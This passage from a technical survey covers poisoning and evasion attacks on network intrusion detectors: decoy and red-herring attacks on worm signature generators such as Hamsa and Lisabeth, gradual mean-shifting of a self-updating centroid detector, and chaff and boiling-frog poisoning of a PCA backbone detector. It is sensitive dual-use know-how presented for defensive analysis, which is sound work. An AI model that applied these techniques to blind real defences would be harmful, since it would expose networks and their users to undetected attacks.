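A worm writer needs an exploit for a flaw that many machines share, and even red herrings only delay a conjunction learner from finding an accurate signature. Someone who wants to block a web page needs no exploit if the initial classifier is a port-scan rule or a honeypot. They can copy the page's normal traffic by visiting it. One successful signature is enough, and further samples of the same kind do not correct it. Autograph has no step for withdrawing a signature, so the page stays blocked until somebody intervenes. Flooding the server could cause a similar outage, but the attacker would have to keep the flood going.

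Barreno and colleagues describe a simpler way to abuse an automatic defense, which doesn't require corrupting any training data. If a system blocks any host that sends intrusions, an attacker can cut off a particular legitimate host by sending intrusions that appear to come from it. An allergy attack is more useful against a page or service, because it affects everyone who requests that page or service.

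Victims are more likely to notice a problem during an allergy attack than during a red herring attack, where the signature seems to work well until the worm gets through. An online shop's customers, for example, will complain if they cannot pay. The shop may still take time to find the cause, because its server has no record of the requests the filter dropped, but removing the bad signature is easy once someone has found it.

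The attack gives the saboteur no control over any machine, so it is most useful to someone who profits from the outage itself, such as a competitor. It could also help a worm's author, because a shop that turned off its filter to restore sales would have no automatic protection against the worm.

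## Attempts to repair signature generators

A generator that learns only from the bytes of captured traffic cannot determine which bytes an exploit needs. Attackers take advantage of this with red herrings and with decoys, which are harmless flows crafted to enter the suspicious pool. Some researchers responded with better ways of choosing tokens. Others ran the vulnerable software to see which bytes mattered, or used features that an exploit requires.

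### Hamsa's greedy choice of tokens

In *Hamsa* (2006), Li, Sanghi and colleagues pointed out that Polygraph's clustering may group worm copies with harmless flows if the copies contain tokens from ordinary traffic. This can happen even when only 1 percent of the suspicious pool is harmless. They proved that finding the best signature in a noisy pool is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case is unlikely to exist. To make the problem manageable, they assumed that a worm's invariants are rare in normal traffic.

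Hamsa considers every string of at least two bytes that occurs in at least 15 percent of the suspicious flows. It builds a signature one token at a time:

1. It rules out any token that would leave the signature matching too many normal flows. The limit u(i) tightens with each step *i*. In the experiments it was 15 percent for the first token, 7.5 percent for the first two together, and half as much again at each further step.
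2. From the remaining tokens, it adds the one that keeps the signature matching the most suspicious flows.
3. It repeats this for up to 15 tokens, then picks the length with the best balance between coverage and false positives.

The assumption is that the invariants themselves can meet these limits. One of them must occur in at most 15 percent of normal flows, that one and a second together in at most 7.5 percent, and so on. The worm's author may fill the rest of the flow with anything. In Polygraph's Apache example, FF BF occurred in 0.008 percent of normal flows, well below the first limit. Li and colleagues argued that this is typical, because most vulnerabilities are in code that normal requests seldom reach.

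Under this assumption they proved a bound on misses. If *w* is the share of worm flows in the suspicious pool and σ is the sum of the limits, the signature misses at most

σ · (1 − w) / w

of the worm flows in the pool. Suppose the pool holds 950 worm flows and 50 harmless ones, and the limits are 20, 8, 4, 2 and 1 percent, which add up to 35 percent. At the first step, a real invariant would match all 950 worm flows. Hamsa prefers another token only if that token matches at least as many flows in total. Such a token can match at most 20 percent of the harmless flows, or 10, so it must still match at least 940 worm flows. Over all five steps the losses come to at most 35 percent of 50, or 17.5 flows, which is 1.84 percent of the worm flows. With 20 percent noise the bound rises to 8.75 percent.

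The proof assumes that the harmless flows in the suspicious pool resemble normal traffic. An attacker who writes decoys can put the same token in all of them, so the 20 percent limit no longer applies to the noise. Li and colleagues acknowledged that deliberate noise injection could break this assumption and left the problem open.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Newsome and colleagues pointed out that the theorem covers only worm flows already in the suspicious pool, not copies that arrive later. In a red herring attack with perfect labels, *w* is 1 and the theorem guarantees no misses among those flows. Polygraph's conjunction learner also matches every sample in its pool, but can still miss 70 percent of new copies.

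Hamsa did much better in the same setting because it stops adding tokens once a signature is specific enough. With 100 samples and 400 spurious features, each present with probability 0.995, it missed 5 percent of new copies. A signature with ten spurious tokens would miss about that share, whereas Polygraph's signature had about 242 spurious tokens.

However, the published design could undo much of this gain. After the greedy search, a refinement step adds every token shared by all the suspicious flows that match the signature. In the red herring example, this would bring back all of the roughly 242 spurious tokens and the 70 percent miss rate. Newsome and colleagues did not mention the step, so their 5 percent figure presumably applies to the greedy search alone.

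Hamsa resists noise better than Polygraph. In one test, Li and colleagues copied 40 tokens from the harmless flows in the pool into each worm sample. With 50 samples and 50 percent noise, Hamsa still found a correct signature, while Polygraph's signature missed every worm. Hamsa was also 64 to 361 times faster in their experiments.

### Decoys that control the order of choice

The simplest dropped red herring attack fails against Hamsa if the attacker cannot predict which spurious tokens Hamsa will choose. Hamsa has to break ties when many tokens match the same number of suspicious flows. Newsome and colleagues showed that an attacker who can add decoys to the suspicious pool can determine the order in which Hamsa chooses tokens.

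Suppose every worm copy contains the spurious tokens *a*, *b* and *c*. The attacker sends one decoy with all three, one with *a* and *b*, and one with only *a*. Token *a* then matches the most suspicious flows, followed by *b* and then *c*, so Hamsa picks *a* first. The attacker leaves *a* out of new copies, which evade the signature until Hamsa has learned from enough of them to switch to *b*. The attacker then leaves out *b* too. With *n* decoys, the attacker can force up to *n* rounds of relearning.

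In *LISABETH* (2008), Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues used decoys to keep the real invariants out of the signature altogether. Their worm copies contain both real and fake invariants, while the decoys contain only fake ones. Every fake invariant therefore appears in more suspicious flows than any real one. If the fake invariants are also rare in normal traffic, Hamsa fills the signature with them. The refinement step does not help, because the signature also matches the decoys, which lack the real invariants.

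With 20 fake tokens, Hamsa produced a single signature made entirely of fakes. The signature matched every worm copy in the pool, since they all contained the fakes, but it missed all later copies. The theorem's conclusion held even though the signature was useless. Hamsa also discarded the flows it had analyzed, so it could not use them to correct the mistake.

### Lisabeth's search over token sets

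Cavallaro and colleagues' own generator, Lisabeth, starts with all tokens that occur in enough suspicious flows, rather than committing to one token at each step. A token that matches less than 1.875 percent of normal flows becomes a signature by itself. Lisabeth combines the rest into pairs, discards pairs that match too few suspicious flows, and turns those that are specific enough into signatures. It repeats this with sets of three, four and more tokens until no sets remain. Fake tokens can add signatures, but they cannot make Lisabeth discard a set of real invariants, because that set still matches every worm copy.

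The paper also states a rule against redundant signatures, which would remove any signature if another matches all the same suspicious flows. In the attack on Hamsa, this rule would delete the correct signature, because the fake tokens match all the worm copies as well as the decoys. The published algorithm is safer because it does not apply the rule.

Cavallaro and colleagues tested Lisabeth on polymorphic versions of three real exploits, including those for Apache and ATPhttpd. In every test, at least one signature for each worm contained only real invariants. The average false positive rate was 0.095 percent. When the pool contained noise, Lisabeth also produced some unwanted signatures from harmless flows. Cavallaro and colleagues suggested handling these signatures with a whitelist.

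They proposed a second defense, a dispersion filter that passes only a few flows from each source address to the learner. They had to switch it off to test the attack because all their flows came from one address, so the results don't show how well it works. The filter would stop a single machine from flooding the pool, but it would do less against a worm on hundreds of machines, since every copy can carry the same list of fake tokens without the machines communicating.

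Cavallaro and colleagues claimed that Lisabeth resists all suspicious-pool poisoning as long as the worm's invariants are present. But their algorithm also requires the invariants to occur in a minimum share of the pool. If that minimum were 15 percent, as in Hamsa, an attacker could send six decoys for every worm copy, reducing worm flows to 14.3 percent of the pool. Lisabeth would then ignore any token found only in those flows. Sending the decoys from infected machines would slow the worm, but the attacker could use other machines.

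The claim also leaves out false positives. Lisabeth limits them for each signature but not in total. If an attacker plants 20 tokens that each occur in a different 1.5 percent of normal flows, all 20 become signatures and together block 30 percent of legitimate traffic. The search makes it much harder for an attacker to displace a correct signature, but it does not stop Lisabeth from also generating harmful ones.

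### Watching the exploit run

A vulnerable server can reveal which bytes an exploit uses. *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) presents TaintCheck, which runs an ordinary server program in an emulator and marks all network data as tainted. Any copy of tainted data, or result of arithmetic on it, is also marked as tainted. TaintCheck raises an alarm if the program tries to jump to a tainted address or uses tainted data as a format string (a template that controls printed output). In the ATPhttpd exploit, it raises the alarm when a function tries to return to an address taken from the attacker's URL.

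A decoy that does not exploit the software triggers no alarm in TaintCheck. In tests, TaintCheck detected all six attacks, three of them real exploits, and raised no false alarms on 158,855 queries to a name server. Attackers can still evade it, for example when a program converts its input through a lookup table, as Microsoft's IIS web server did. The output is then untainted, so TaintCheck can lose track of the attack.

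Accurate labels do not stop red herrings, so the learner also needs better features. TaintCheck can trace an overwritten return address back to the bytes in the request that supplied it. For an attack on ATPhttpd, Newsome and Song used the three most significant bytes of this address as a signature. These bytes occurred in only one of 59,250 recorded web connections, and a single worm sample was enough to find them. Newsome and Song also proposed detecting filler by checking which bytes the program never uses in any significant way, but they had not built this.

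TaintCheck slowed programs by a factor of 1.5 to 40, although a small web page still took only about 25 milliseconds, up from one. Liang and Sekar, in *Fast and Automated Generation of Attack Signatures* (2005), avoided constant tracking by examining the server's memory only after an attack had crashed it. Their system, COVERS, places code and data at random addresses, so an exploit usually jumps to the wrong place and causes a crash. It then finds the corrupted pointer and searches recent input for the bytes around it. COVERS added less than 10 percent to the server's running time and produced a signature within 10 milliseconds, usually from one sample. It can fail if the server decodes the input before copying it, because the bytes in memory no longer match those that arrived.

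One COVERS signature was for a flaw in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The attack used a 421-byte field in a type of message that had never exceeded 204 bytes in normal use, so COVERS blocked anything over 420 bytes. Because the limit depends on the attack sample, a shorter exploit might get under it. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) pursued the more ambitious goal of a signature that describes every input able to exploit a flaw, derived from the program itself rather than from the bytes of one attack.

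### Signatures based on field length

To overflow a buffer, an attacker must send a field longer than the buffer. LESG, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2007, also uses this property, but without running the server. It splits each message into its fields and looks for one that is unusually long in suspicious traffic.

For each field, the algorithm finds a length that at most 0.1 percent of normal flows exceed, and keeps the field if at least 1 percent of suspicious flows exceed it. It then adjusts the length to improve the balance between coverage and false positives. After that, it repeatedly selects the signature that covers the most suspicious flows not yet covered. A signature with no false positives must newly cover at least 1 percent of the original suspicious pool, and any other must newly cover at least 5 percent.

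These minimums give LESG a guarantee against decoys of any design, which Hamsa lacks. Suppose decoys make up 90 percent of the suspicious pool. Each harmful signature must cover at least 5 percent of the pool, so decoys can produce at most 18 of them. At 0.1 percent each, these signatures cause at most 1.8 percent false positives. LESG can omit the worm's own signature only if it would add less than 1 percent of the pool to what the other signatures already cover, which is at most 10 percent of the worm flows. The bound assumes that the worm's fields are clearly longer than normal ones and that the attacker cannot change the lengths seen in normal traffic.

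The attacker can still start with a very long field and shorten it whenever a new signature appears. LESG counters this by setting the limit halfway between the normal and suspicious lengths, so each round roughly halves the number of bytes he can still cut. If he starts 4,000 bytes above the minimum, he gets about 12 rounds, compared with 400 for a dropped red herring attack with 800 bytes of padding.

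In tests on eight worms, LESG missed at most 1 percent of new copies and wrongly flagged no more than about 0.01 percent of normal flows. These tests used ordinary traffic as noise, so only the proof supports the guarantee against crafted decoys. LESG also needs a parser for each protocol and works only for buffer overflows. Li and colleagues examined 18 such vulnerabilities and found one with no length signature, in an FTP server that overflowed when an attacker created many nested directories, each with a name of normal length.

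### When running the vulnerable software is worth it

Sampling can reduce the burden of a slow monitor. Newsome and Song estimated that TaintCheck would detect a new worm after about 100 infections if a tenth of vulnerable servers each checked a tenth of their requests. Running the monitor on a honeypot would not delay any legitimate users.

The need for the right software is harder to avoid. A monitor recognizes an exploit only if it runs a version with the flaw, so a system that protects many networks would have to run many programs in many versions. LESG doesn't have to run any of these programs, which makes it easier to deploy at a network gateway. But a worm that spreads widely has to attack software that many machines run, so defenders can concentrate on those programs. A few monitored servers running them seem well worth having, because they keep decoys out of the pool and give the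 learner bytes that the exploit demonstrably used.

Such servers could also check signatures from a faster generator. A monitor can replay the flows that match a new signature and see whether they exploit the software. A signature based on a shop's payment page would fail this test as soon as an ordinary customer's request matched it, because replaying the request would not exploit the software. The test would work even if the page was too new to appear in any recorded traffic.

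## Shifting a self-updating detector's idea of normal

A self-updating anomaly detector such as PAYL, unlike a signature generator, learns from traffic it has accepted as normal. An attacker can therefore send slightly unusual requests, wait for the detector to absorb them, and then send slightly more unusual ones. None of these requests raises an alarm, and if the attacker continues long enough, the detector will accept an exploit it would once have flagged.

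How long this takes depends on what the detector does with its old data. Researchers worked out this relationship for a detector simple enough to analyze exactly.

### A detector made of a mean and a radius

The detector treats each request or packet as a point in space, with coordinates such as its byte frequencies. It computes the mean *c* of *n* clean training points and accepts a new point x as normal if

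‖x − c‖ ≤ r,

that is, if x lies within a ball of radius *r* around the mean. Accepted points join the training data and move the mean, while the detector discards rejected points. The radius stays fixed.

The analysis grew out of an email virus detector built at Berkeley. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls that the designers never considered that someone might contaminate its training data. Nelson studied this problem in a 2005 master's thesis, using the ball because it was easier to analyze than the virus detector's own method. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues presented the results in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* and credited the thesis. Nelson and Joseph published the analysis separately the same year, in *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (2006).

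All of this work assumed that the detector never discards old data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, dropped that assumption and also considered attackers who control only part of the traffic. Their longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), added a limit on false positives, which was already in its 2010 preprint.

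Kloft and Laskov regard PAYL and Anagram as versions of this detector with their own distance measures. The comparison fits PAYL better, because Anagram lacks the averaging that would slow an attacker down.

They kept the radius fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms. A rule that updated the radius automatically would give attackers something else to poison.

### Moving the mean when the detector keeps everything

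Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit that lies outside the ball. He knows the algorithm and the current mean, and for now he supplies every new point. His best choice is the point where the line from the mean to the exploit crosses the ball's boundary. The detector would reject anything farther out, and any other point in the ball would move the mean less toward the exploit.

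If the detector holds *n* points and keeps them all, the first attack point moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points the total shift is

r · (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≤ r · ln(1 + i/n).

Moving the mean by *D* radii therefore takes at least n·(e^D − 1) points. With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 points and brings exploits up to four radii from the original mean inside the detector's boundary. A shift of five radii takes about 147,000. Barreno and colleagues gave this exponential bound. The derivation above follows Kloft and Laskov, who proved it differently.

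Initial clean data makes the detector much harder to shift. Barreno and colleagues first considered a detector with no initial data, for which the bound is only e^(D−1) points for a shift of D radii, or about seven points for three radii.

They also allowed for a detector that retrains only from time to time. Between two retrainings the ball does not move, so the mean can shift by at most one radius per retraining, however many points the attacker sends. Points from early rounds also weigh the mean down and make it harder to move later. The best plan is to multiply the total amount of data by the same factor in every round. Nelson showed that this is equivalent to stacking blocks so that they reach as far as possible over the edge of a precipice. With *T* retrainings, the attacker needs at least

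n · ((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1)

points. For n = 1,000 and a shift of three radii, this gives:

| Retrainings during the attack | Attack points needed |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 34,400 |
| 100 | 20,000 |
| No limit | 19,100 |

Retraining weekly would therefore force the attacker either to wait months or to send far more traffic, but it would also make the detector slower to follow legitimate changes.

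### What changes when old data drops out

Nelson acknowledged that a detector which keeps everything adapts less and less as its data accumulates. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors with a fixed window of *n* points, where each accepted point replaces an older one. Across the two papers they considered four rules for choosing what to remove:

- Oldest-out removes the point that has been in the window longest.
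- Random-out removes a point at random.
- Nearest-out removes the point closest to the new one.
- Average-out removes the equivalent of one average point, so the detector needs to store only the mean.

Under average-out, a new point x changes the mean from *c* to c + (x − c)/n. A point on the boundary always moves it by r/n, no matter how many came before. After *i* attack points the shift is

r · i/n.

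With n = 1,000, moving the mean three radii now takes 3,000 points instead of 19,000, and each further radius takes only another 1,000. Random-out gives the same result on average.

Kloft and Laskov treat oldest-out, an ordinary sliding window, as a similar case, but it is considerably weaker. The first *n* attack points replace the original training points, which lie around the original mean. As the mean moves away from them, each replacement shifts it by more than r/n. With n = 1,000, an attacker needs only about 1,670 points to move the mean three radii, and in the long run the mean moves about twice as fast as under average-out.

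Nearest-out is meant to preserve variety in the window, but an attacker can still shift the mean by choosing which points to replace. A cluster of attack points would mostly replace one another and leave the legitimate points in place. So for each point in the window, he looks at the part of the ball where that point would be the nearest neighbor and finds the spot farthest ahead of it in the direction of the exploit. He then sends the point that gives the largest gain. He also has to replace some points before the ball moves past their regions, because otherwise they would stay in the window permanently and hold the mean back.

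Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack on windows of 100 random points, with 500 attack points and between 2 and 100 dimensions. The mean moved at a steady rate in every case. In two dimensions the shift was comparable to that of a detector that keeps everything, but in 100 dimensions nearest-out did slightly worse than average-out. Network data usually has many dimensions, more than 16 million if the features are three-byte strings. Kloft and Laskov found that about 250 directions accounted for 99 percent of the variation in their web requests, but even 250 were enough for the attack to progress about as fast as against average-out.

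### Following real change

Suppose a site receives 1,000 requests a day and its detector has kept a year of them. A redesign then shifts legitimate requests by half a radius. Even if the detector accepts every new request, its mean will take another year to move halfway to the new position. A detector with a 1,000-point average-out window moves 63 percent of the way in a day.

An attacker benefits from the same difference. If he could send all 1,000 requests a day himself, he would need 19 years to move the first detector's mean by three radii, but three days to move the second's. Both effects depend on how much weight each new point gets, and the detector has no basis for giving a legitimate request more weight than an attacker's, since it has accepted both as normal.

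A longer window, which Kloft and Laskov suggest as a compromise, slows the attack and the detector's adaptation in the same proportion. A smaller radius makes each attack point less effective but causes more false alarms. Neither kind of memory works after an abrupt change that puts legitimate traffic outside the ball, because the detector rejects the new traffic and never learns from it. An operator then has to retrain the detector.

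Detectors other than the mean-and-radius detector are also vulnerable to gradual attacks. The boiling frog attack, for example, uses a similar approach against a detector that models traffic across a whole network. Kloft and Laskov also pointed out that a self-updating detector that cleans its own training data is still vulnerable if the attacker's points pass the cleaning step.

### Legitimate traffic pulls the mean back

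So far the attacker has supplied every new point. On a working site, legitimate requests also arrive and pull the mean back toward its original position. Kloft and Laskov modeled this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability ν. They assumed that legitimate points average to the original mean and that the detector accepts them all.

Suppose the mean has already moved *D* radii under average-out. An attack point moves it another 1/n radii, and a legitimate point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is therefore

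(ν − (1 − ν)·D) / n,

which falls to zero when

D = ν / (1 − ν).

The expected shift approaches a limit set by the attacker's share of the traffic but never exceeds it. An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can move the mean by up to 0.053 radii, and one with 20 percent by up to 0.25 radii. A shift of three radii requires 75 percent. If the attacker's share is too small to move the mean far enough for the detector to accept an exploit, sending traffic for longer does not help.

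Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for a detector that keeps all its data. The comparison is uneven because the exponential bound assumes that the attacker controls all the traffic. The protection here comes from the legitimate traffic. Under the same assumptions, a detector that kept all its data would have the same limit and would approach it much more slowly.

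The limit also applies only to the average outcome. The mean fluctuates around its expected path, more so when the window is small, so an attacker with slightly too little traffic might still succeed by chance. The model leaves out changes in legitimate traffic, which are the reason the detector updates itself. If that traffic drifts toward the exploit, the attacker doesn't have to move the mean as far.

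### A cap on false positives

Once the ball has moved, some legitimate requests may fall outside it. The detector discards these false positives, so fewer legitimate requests remain to pull the mean back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov proposed that if the share of legitimate requests the detector rejects exceeds a cap α, the operator should stop the updates and restore a safe earlier model.

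With this cap, the expected shift is at most

(ν + α·(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)·(1 − α)).

The proof assumes that legitimate traffic is spread symmetrically around the original mean along the direction of the attack. When α is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier limit. For an attacker with 5 percent of the traffic, a cap of 0.5 percent gives a limit of 0.058 radii instead of 0.053, so letting the detector reject legitimate requests weakens the guarantee only slightly.

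The operator has to estimate the false positive rate before the detector learns from the new data. Kloft and Laskov suggested storing incoming data until the estimate is reliable, for example for 24 hours. The operator also needs a way to recognize which flagged requests are harmless.

Legitimate changes in traffic can trigger the cap too. If a change like the PDF uploads that PAYL flagged arrived all at once, a cap of 0.5 percent would turn off updates just when the model needed updating. An attacker might also turn off updates by sending harmless but odd requests, if the operator counted them as false positives. The detector would then keep an outdated model and raise more false alarms as real traffic changed.

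### Tests with web requests and exploits

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on ten days of web requests recorded at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random and added 69 attacks based on 20 exploits from Metasploit, a security testing toolkit. They represented each request by the three-byte strings it contained and scaled the resulting points to the same length. They set the radius so that the detector rejected 0.1 percent of normal requests.

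In the first experiment the attacker had full control, and the detector used nearest-out with a window of 250 requests. The attack succeeded for all 20 exploits after roughly 5 to 88 requests, or 2 to 35 percent of the window. The mean moved at about half the theoretical speed of average-out.

It moved more slowly because the attacker has to send actual requests, and the ideal point may not correspond to any string of bytes. Finding the closest match is NP-hard, so Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of ordinary requests in suitable proportions. The resulting requests can be conspicuously long. The attacker can put the material where a web server will ignore it, such as in the body of a request that does not need one or in an invented header.

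The problem is harder for versions of the detector that use a nonlinear transformation to draw more complex boundaries. The bounds still apply, but *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that Kloft and Laskov's method could construct attack points for these versions only in the transformed space, which an attacker can't access in practice.

For the case of limited control, they measured how far each exploit lay outside the ball and calculated the share of traffic needed to reach it. These four exploits cover the range:

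| Exploit | Distance outside the ball, in radii | Share of traffic needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Simulations with average-out agreed well with these figures. The attack for the WebDAV exploit succeeded with 16 percent of the traffic and failed with 14 percent. The attack for the WebAdmin exploit succeeded with 6 percent and failed with 4.5 percent.

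All 20 exploits lay less than a fifth of a radius outside the ball. The radius must be large enough to include nearly all legitimate requests, and scaling every request to the same length limits how far any of them can be from the mean. At such short distances, the exponential bound offers little protection. With 1,000 training points, reaching the WebDAV exploit takes at least 196 attack points if the detector keeps every point, compared with 179 under average-out. The advantage of keeping every point becomes large only for shifts of several radii.

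False positives would not necessarily reveal such a small shift either. Kloft and Laskov tracked them during simulated attacks and judged that a cap of 0.5 percent was reasonable and would not disrupt normal operation. But this cap barely changes the share of traffic an attacker needs. For the WebDAV exploit, the formula with the cap gives a minimum of 14.8 percent, so an attacker with 16 percent of the traffic could still succeed without exceeding the cap.

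Kloft and Laskov considered the need to control 5 to 15 percent of the traffic a potentially major obstacle at busy sites. It would have been a minor obstacle at the site they recorded, which received about 14,500 requests a day, because an attacker could make up 16 percent of the traffic by sending about two requests a minute. With a 1,000-point average-out window, the expected shift would reach the WebDAV exploit in about five hours. At a site with a thousand times as much traffic, the attacker would have to send 32 requests a second. A limit on requests per address could stop one machine from sending that many, but not an attacker who could spread them over a few hundred infected machines.

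## Poisoning a PCA traffic detector, and the robust statistics that answered it

The detectors described so far examine individual packets, requests or connections. An Internet provider can also look for attacks in the total volume of traffic on its backbone, the high-capacity links between cities. A denial-of-service attack floods a target with traffic, which raises the volume on every link it crosses. In 2009, researchers at Berkeley and Intel showed that an attacker could train a well-known detector of this kind to overlook such a flood. They also proposed a replacement that used robust statistics, which are estimates that a few extreme values cannot change much.

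### Detecting a flood from link volumes

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot introduced the original detector in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004). Traffic enters a backbone at one site, crosses several links and leaves at another. Many providers lacked the resources to measure each route separately, but their routers already counted the bytes on each link. A flood on one route adds the same amount to each link along it. The flood can be hard to see on any single link, because the link also carries traffic from many other routes and its volume varies widely over the day.

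The detector analyzes all the links together. The traffic volumes at a given moment form a list with one number per link, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per link. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts each link's average and finds the direction in which the points vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

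The two backbones that Lakhina and colleagues studied had more than 40 links each, but three or four components captured most of the variance. The first two mainly followed the daily rhythm common to all links. The detector treats the first four components as normal traffic. For a new measurement y and the training average m, it computes the residual

e = (y − m) − (the part of y − m that lies along the first four components),

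and raises an alarm if the length of e exceeds a threshold δ. A formula known as the Q-statistic sets δ for a chosen false alarm rate, on the assumption that traffic volumes roughly follow a normal distribution.

On a week of traffic from Sprint's European backbone, the detector found all nine large anomalies and raised one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. On Abilene, a backbone that connected American universities, it found five of six, with ten false alarms in 1,002 intervals.

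Not all routes are equally easy to monitor. Let *r* be the length of the residual that one byte of extra traffic on a route produces. An attack of *b* bytes is certain to raise an alarm if

b > 2δ / r.

The factor of two allows for normal traffic, whose own residual can have a length of up to δ and may partly cancel the attack's. Lakhina and colleagues pointed out that the components tend to line up with the routes whose traffic varies most. On those routes *r* is small, so an attack has to be larger to guarantee detection. An attacker can deliberately reduce *r* on a route by making its traffic vary more.

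### Turning a component toward the attack

A simple example is a network with two links whose traffic rises and falls together over the day. This shared variation has a standard deviation of 100 Mbit/s on each link, and each link also has 10 Mbit/s of independent noise. The first principal component then weights both links equally. If the detector treats only this component as normal, an attack that sends 100 Mbit/s over link 2 alone has a residual of 100/√2, or about 71 Mbit/s.

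During training, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, over link 2 in a randomly chosen half of the intervals. This increases the variance of link 2 but not that of link 1, so the component turns toward link 2. If the chaff's variance is *w* times the variance of the daily cycle, the component points in the ratio 1:k, where

w = k − 1/k.

The attack's residual shrinks as the component turns:

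| Chaff when on (Mbit/s) | Relative variance *w* | Component, link 1 to link 2 | Residual of the attack (Mbit/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1:1 | 71 |
| 245 | 1.5 | 1:2 | 45 |
| 327 | 2.67 | 1:3 | 32 |
| 438 | 4.8 | 1:5 | 20 |

Chaff also raises a threshold set from the training residuals. These residuals grow because the turned component describes the daily cycle less well. With 245 Mbit/s of chaff, their standard deviation rises from 10 to about 71 Mbit/s, and the detector would miss the attack. The effect is large here because the detector has only one component. With four, one can turn toward the attack while the others still describe the daily cycle.

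### What the attacker knows

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies an attacker who plans to flood a target through a provider's network along a particular route. He controls a router or some customers' machines at the site where the route begins. He can add traffic there, but he cannot delay or remove anyone else's. He does not falsify the router's reports, because they would then disagree with those from neighboring sites. The provider retrains the detector every week, so the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, throughout one week and floods his target in the next.

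They compared three attackers:

- The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic. In each interval he decides at random whether to send a fixed amount of chaff.
- The locally informed attacker sees the current volume on the link where his traffic enters. He sends chaff only when this volume *x* exceeds a level α, usually the average, and the amount is (x − α)^θ. A larger θ makes the attack stronger.
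- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues considered this unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method.

The local attacker does better than the uninformed one because variance depends on squared distances from the average. Adding 10 units to a measurement already 20 above average increases its squared distance by 500, from 400 to 900, while adding 10 units to an average measurement increases it by only 100.

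The global attacker seeks the chaff that allows the largest undetected flood for a fixed total volume of chaff. Rubinstein and colleagues could not solve this optimization problem exactly, so they assumed that the main components all carry equal variance, which is not true of real traffic. In the simplified problem, the attacker maximizes the size of the traffic summed along the target route's links.

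The solution puts all the chaff on the target route, rather than on a very busy route that dominates the principal components and shares some links with the target. A local attacker therefore already sends chaff to the right place, and the global attacker's advantage is knowing when to send it and how much.

### Evasion rates on Abilene

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attacks on Abilene traffic from 2004. The network then had 12 sites, giving 144 routes. The data covered 54 links, counting each direction separately and including the links into and out of each site. They trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. They chose these two weeks from the 24 available because the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest attacks on them.

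For each route, Rubinstein and colleagues simulated a flood in every five-minute interval of the test week, about 290,000 floods in all. They poisoned one route at a time and averaged the results. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 percent of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the target route's links by 10 percent, the detector missed 28 percent with the local attacker's chaff and 38 percent with the global attacker's. With about 30 percent chaff, the global attacker evaded detection more than 90 percent of the time, though they thought that much extra traffic would probably reveal the attack.

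Rubinstein and colleagues noted that an attacker with a 28 percent chance of success could try again, but each failed attempt would also raise an alarm. An attacker who needs a single flood to go unnoticed would still probably fail.

The chaff is also larger relative to the target route's traffic than the 10 percent figure suggests. Each route crossed 4.5 links on average, so a link carried about 12 routes. If all routes carried equal traffic, adding 10 percent to the traffic on a link would more than double the traffic on the target route. A provider that measured routes separately might easily notice this, but the detector was meant to avoid the need for those measurements.

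Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. A lower threshold catches more floods but also causes more false alarms. With 20 percent chaff from the local attacker, the detector was close to random guessing at every threshold. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier abstract from the same group, reported that treating more components as normal did not help either.

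Two routes were vulnerable even without chaff. Nelson, a member of the group, calculated *r* for every route in each of the 24 weeks. The median was above 1 for 99 percent of the routes, so each byte of attack traffic added at least one byte to the length of the residual. But *r* was consistently low on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles. An attacker could often have evaded the detector there without any preparation, and poisoning let him use almost any other route as well.

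### The boiling frog attack

A sudden 10 or 20 percent rise in traffic may attract attention, so the attacker can instead start with a little chaff and add more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in slowly heated water until it boils. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, presented 2009) used the same image for an attack on systems that estimate the delay between computers on a network. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied poisoning of neural detectors in industrial control systems.

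The detector tries to clean its own training data. At the end of each week it discards every interval in which it raised an alarm, then retrains on the rest. The attack works as follows:

1. The detector trains on a clean week.
2. The attacker adds a small amount of chaff during the second week. Most of it raises no alarm, so it stays in the training data.
3. The retrained detector has a component that points slightly more toward the target route, and it tolerates slightly more chaff there.
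4. The attacker increases the chaff and repeats the process until he is ready to launch the flood.

Training on only the latest week helps the attacker because the first retraining discards the clean week. A short window also helped the attacker against the self-updating mean.

Rubinstein and colleagues could not test this properly on real traffic, because the Abilene data changed so much over six months that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning. They therefore generated artificial traffic with the same daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional harmless spikes, but no long-term change. These conditions favored the detector, since there was no real drift to confuse with the attack.

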